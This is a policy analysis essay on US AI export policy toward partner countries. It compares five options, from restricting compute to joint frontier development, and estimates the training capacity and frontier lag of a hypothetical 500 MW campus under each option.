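Concentration hasn't made agreement easy so far. Two countries host most of the world's AI compute, yet Fortune (2026) reports that the July signatories believe the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, accepts that a halt would give up America's lead, cost industry money and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Those objections would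 be just as strong if only two countries were negotiating. Keeping partner states from developing frontier AI would avoid adding another difficulty, but the main ones would remain.

### What concentration would cost

Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks countries without frontier AI could end up at the mercy of those that have it. Just after the June order, Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that Washington had cut off its allies as collateral damage of a domestic policy. In an interview that Reed published, he warned that a dominant power might one day want a weaker country's land or a military base, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

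This argument depends on the best models giving their owners a decisive advantage. Open-weight models are only about four months behind on general work, so a country without a frontier developer isn't helpless. It would be in much more danger if the gap grew. Leicht expects the gap to grow if governments keep the best models secret, because followers need to use a model to copy it.

The June order also exposed a single point of failure, since one letter to one company made two of the best models unavailable to everyone. Having frontier developers under several governments would make such a loss less likely. Spreading data centres across countries also makes AI services more resilient, but requiring each country to keep everything at home can make them less so. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) points out that Emirati rules on where data may be stored limited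 the use of Amazon's backups in other countries, which made the Iranian strikes more damaging. It also cites a 2021 fire in Strasbourg, in which thousands of customers of the French company OVH lost data.

The fear of losing allies to China is more convincing for models than for chips. Several governments already build on Alibaba's Qwen, whereas American chip controls pushed the UAE away from Chinese technology and towards Washington (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). A partner can download a Chinese model for free and run it on American chips, so it doesn't have to choose a side. Getting Chinese models this way may become harder, because Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a retreat from open weights, according to CNAS.

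### Five policies for Washington

| Policy | What partners get | What Washington withholds | Who argues for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict partners' compute | Small clusters and American models over the internet | Any large cluster | The Biden administration, for most countries outside its closest allies | Partners turn to China, or the United States can't power the chips it keeps |
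| Supply sub-frontier capacity | Chips for sites smaller than the largest American ones | Frontier-scale training sites | Egan | Partners' sites outgrow the limit |
| Export the full American stack | Chips, cloud services, models and applications in one package | Control of the underlying technology | The Trump administration | Partners reject the package or use only parts of it |
| Guarantee access | A promise of continued access to models | The means to train them | Woodward and Rogoyski; Leicht, for now | Washington breaks the promise in an emergency |
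| Develop frontier models jointly | A share in a frontier laboratory | Sole control of it | Egan, for Australia and Britain | Members fall out, or secrets leak |

The case for keeping chips in the United States has become stronger. CNAS reports that chip production began to limit the growth of AI computing in 2026. Egan nevertheless argues that restriction alone would alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. China is already putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund. Egan also expects slow permits to push American companies' data centres abroad if the United States can't supply enough power.

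Egan instead proposes that the United States and its closest allies control the largest clusters while American companies supply smaller, sub-frontier ones elsewhere. She would also offer partners useful AI applications so they feel less need for their own frontier compute. Washington could also work with the UAE in poorer countries, as Microsoft has done with the Emirati company G42 on a $1 billion data-centre project in Kenya.

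The upper limit of "sub-frontier" is hard to define. A fixed limit would soon be out of date, because the compute used in frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. If the limit rose with the frontier, partners could always build what had counted as a frontier cluster a year or two earlier. The full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi could hold about 2.1 million GPUs, enough for a 100-day training run about three times as large as the earlier guess for today's largest. That campus fits Egan's policy only if several companies share it and Americans control most of the chips.

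In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies put together packages of AI technology and compete for federal support to sell them abroad. The Trump administration tells buyers that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology".

CNAS doubts that this will persuade them. In February, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign platforms. CNAS proposes making the package more attractive by adding American open-weight models, work for local companies and confidential computing, which hides a customer's data even from the cloud company processing it. Confidential computing costs more, and customers could still lose access to the service. By August, CNAS was saying that full foreign adoption of American AI was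 "neither realistic nor wise" as a goal.

Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, covers the supply chain behind these packages. It gives partners a chance to be suppliers and investors as well as customers, but it doesn't determine who gets chips. The UAE was one of the eight initial participants, yet it still needed a separate Commerce Department rule in July 2026 for access to chips.

Washington may not have long to make this offer. Stanford FSI says the US lead in frontier AI gives the country a narrow and probably shrinking window to influence how the technology spreads.

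Dependent countries could directly address the fear of a cut-off by negotiating guaranteed access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this because businesses and governments that lost access in June had no contractual remedy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that a country able to build about a gigawatt in one to two years could ask a laboratory for "access parity" in return. This presumably means getting the same models at the same time as American customers.

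A contract with a laboratory wouldn't bind the Commerce Department, whose June order overrode Anthropic's obligations to its customers. A treaty could bind the government, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. It would also almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which was the reason Washington gave in June. A more realistic agreement might promise some notice, limit an emergency suspension to a few weeks and let allied governments keep using the models for defence. Even Leicht, who prefers access deals for now, doubts that economic incentives can bind the current administration.

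**Joint development.** Egan proposes bringing Australia and Britain into frontier development through AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. They could provide sites and power that American developers lack at home. An American-led project wouldn't create another independent centre, so it would complicate a slowdown less than a separate allied laboratory would. But the allies would expect a say in any decision to pause, and more people would have access to the model weights and methods.

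### The dispute among partners' advisers

Like most advisers, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks it unrealistic for a partner to build everything itself. It recommends agency, interoperability and openness instead. A country following this advice would want systems that work with several suppliers' technology, so that it could switch suppliers.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* describes four options for partners: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several places. These options can overlap, as in the UAE, which has aligned with Washington on chips while using some Chinese models.

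Specialisation works only if a country keeps what it builds. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. García-Herrero and Dutta propose in *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) that countries coordinate their specialities, since every state except the United States and China depends on at least one of the two. Brookings suggests that countries also make binding commitments to buy from one another, which would give their companies steady customers and revenue that banks would lend against.

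Joshi's example of "managed interdependence" is a February 2026 agreement to build a supercomputer in India. The UAE provides the money, the American company Cerebras helps to supply the hardware, and Indian rules govern the data. India gets more computing capacity, and the UAE gets a foothold in a huge market. The planned machine would run at 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If that is its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it would match about 3,200 GB300-class GPUs. This is useful for Indian researchers but far too small for frontier training.

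Joshi also argues that the UAE has secured reliable access to frontier AI by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies. Her essay came out on 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic showed that this access wasn't reliable. Interdependence seems to have helped the UAE negotiate for chips in July, but it didn't protect the country in an emergency.

Other advisers put more weight on using AI than on making it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. CSET finds that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. A hospital system that uses a foreign model well may gain more than one that waits for a weaker national model, as long as the foreign model stays available.

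Leicht is the sharpest critic of national AI projects. Schwab and colleagues summarise his earlier work as arguing that the urge for sovereignty is a misguided reflex that leaves countries on a "permanent periphery". In *The Moonshot* he accepts that a sovereign frontier model could be necessary if America is unreliable enough, but he calls anything cheaper than a full attempt "sovereignty theatre".

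In his full attempt, a coalition led by the EU, Canada and Australia would spend about $500 billion over four years. That includes $275–300 billion for 3 million chips and their data centres, $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for measures to maintain public support, such as electricity subsidies. At the $83,000 per GPU used earlier, the chips and data centres would cost about $250 billion, so his estimate is reasonable if an inexperienced buyer has to pay extra.

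It may still be too low. All 3 million chips could do about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 4.5 times the compute guessed for today's largest run. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, the leaders will reach that size in about 11 months, long before a four-year project has all its chips. Leicht admits that his numbers could be far off.

The coalition would also need American chips. Leicht proposes that it protect its supply by threatening to withhold European chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, questions whether controlling such supplies gives a country leverage.

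Leicht argues against cheaper projects because a national model some months behind the frontier doesn't solve the problem of losing access. If Washington restricts access to the best models, the national model isn't good enough, and otherwise the country can import a better one. He would still encourage developers of such models through ordinary economic policy, partly because they slightly weaken American companies' bargaining position. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

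That warning is fair. Leicht's two cases leave out short or partial cut-offs, like the one in June, in which a weaker model could keep a tax office or a hospital running. But a downloaded model could do the same job for much less money than one trained domestically.

### One request under all five policies

Suppose a partner asks Washington for chips for a 500 MW campus. Its national company would own and use half of them, and American companies would have the rest.

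Estimates of how many GPUs a 500 MW campus could hold vary widely. Mistral's site near Paris has 13,800 GB300s and 44 MW of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At that ratio, 500 MW would support about 157,000 GPUs. Leicht's figure of 3 million chips in 5–6 GW would mean 250,000 to 300,000. The Bernstein figures used earlier fall in between, at about 213,000 for the campus. The partner's half would be about 106,000.

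On the earlier assumptions of 100 days and 35% utilisation, the partner's half could do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1.6 times the estimate for Grok 4, but only 16% of the guess of 5 × 10²⁷ for today's largest run. Larger runs and better methods together multiply the leaders' effective compute by about 14 a year, so the partner's lag in years would be roughly:

lag = ln(5 × 10²⁷ ÷ partner's largest run) ÷ ln(14)

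For 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives a lag of about eight months. It assumes that the partner already has a team as good as the leaders' and knows their methods, so the real lag would be longer.

| Policy | Terms for the campus | GPUs the partner's company controls | Largest 100-day run, FLOP | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict partners' compute | The cap from the old diffusion framework, with the company getting all of it | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 16 months |
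| Supply sub-frontier capacity | 20% for the company, as in the UAE deal; American companies run the rest | 43,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 12 months |
| Export the full American stack | Half for the company, if it buys American cloud software and models too | 106,000 | 8.0 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| Guarantee access | An American laboratory runs everything, reserves half for serving the partner and promises equal access to new models | 0 | None | No model of its own |
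| Develop frontier models jointly | The whole campus joins a shared project | 0 alone; a say over 213,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷, jointly | 5 months, using this campus alone |

These terms are illustrations, since nobody has published detailed rules for such a request. The most generous grant, 106,000 GPUs, is more than five times the strictest, 20,000, but measured by compute it puts a company only eight months closer to the frontier. If Washington then refused all further chips, a company with either grant would fall about another seven months behind each year. The right to buy replacements therefore matters at least as much to a partner as its share of the first delivery.

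If Washington restricted the campus, the campus would shrink to about 46 MW. Washington should worry if the partner then signed a contract with Huawei, or if the withheld chips sat unused in American warehouses for lack of electricity. The partner might also rent chips in another country, which would let it keep building models but on chips that someone else controls.

**Under sub-frontier supply,** the partner might also have to pay for an equally large data centre in the United States. According to Egan, the UAE deal requires G42 to match each facility it builds at home with one in the United States. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $17.5 billion, and the matching site would cost the same. An early sign of failure would be the national company renting back the American companies' chips for one large training run. Another would be a request for a second campus before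 the first was full, especially if Washington had promised a percentage of the chips without setting a maximum number.

A partner that buys the full package could have less control than the number of GPUs it owns suggests. An American cloud company might still run the servers, and even at locally operated sites, the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure would remain American or under American control, according to the February CNAS commentary. Washington would see the policy as failing if the company used the chips mainly to run Qwen, a Chinese model, and the partner would if its engineers never learned to run the cluster without American help.

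With guaranteed access, the partner would give up training models and get better ones than it could build. It should watch whether new models reach its officials on the same day as American customers. Even a delay of a few weeks would break the promise, and it might come before any formal order. The partner would also be offering 500 MW, half the gigawatt that Leicht suggested as a basis for such a deal, so it might have to accept less than full parity.

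Whether a partner could enter a joint project depends on which country it is. Egan's proposal would admit Australia but not Saudi Arabia, because she wants to keep frontier training among the closest allies. The first sign of trouble might be a dispute over who could keep a copy of the weights, or American researchers withholding their best methods. A partner that could take back its half of the campus at short notice could also stop a training run that everyone else had paid for.

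A slowdown agreement would have to cover the campus under every policy except restriction, under which the campus might be too small to matter. Its 213,000 GPUs could together do a training run about three times the size of Grok 4's. If Washington wanted inspectors to have access during a pause, making that a condition of the first export licence would be much easier than asking for it once the chips were running.
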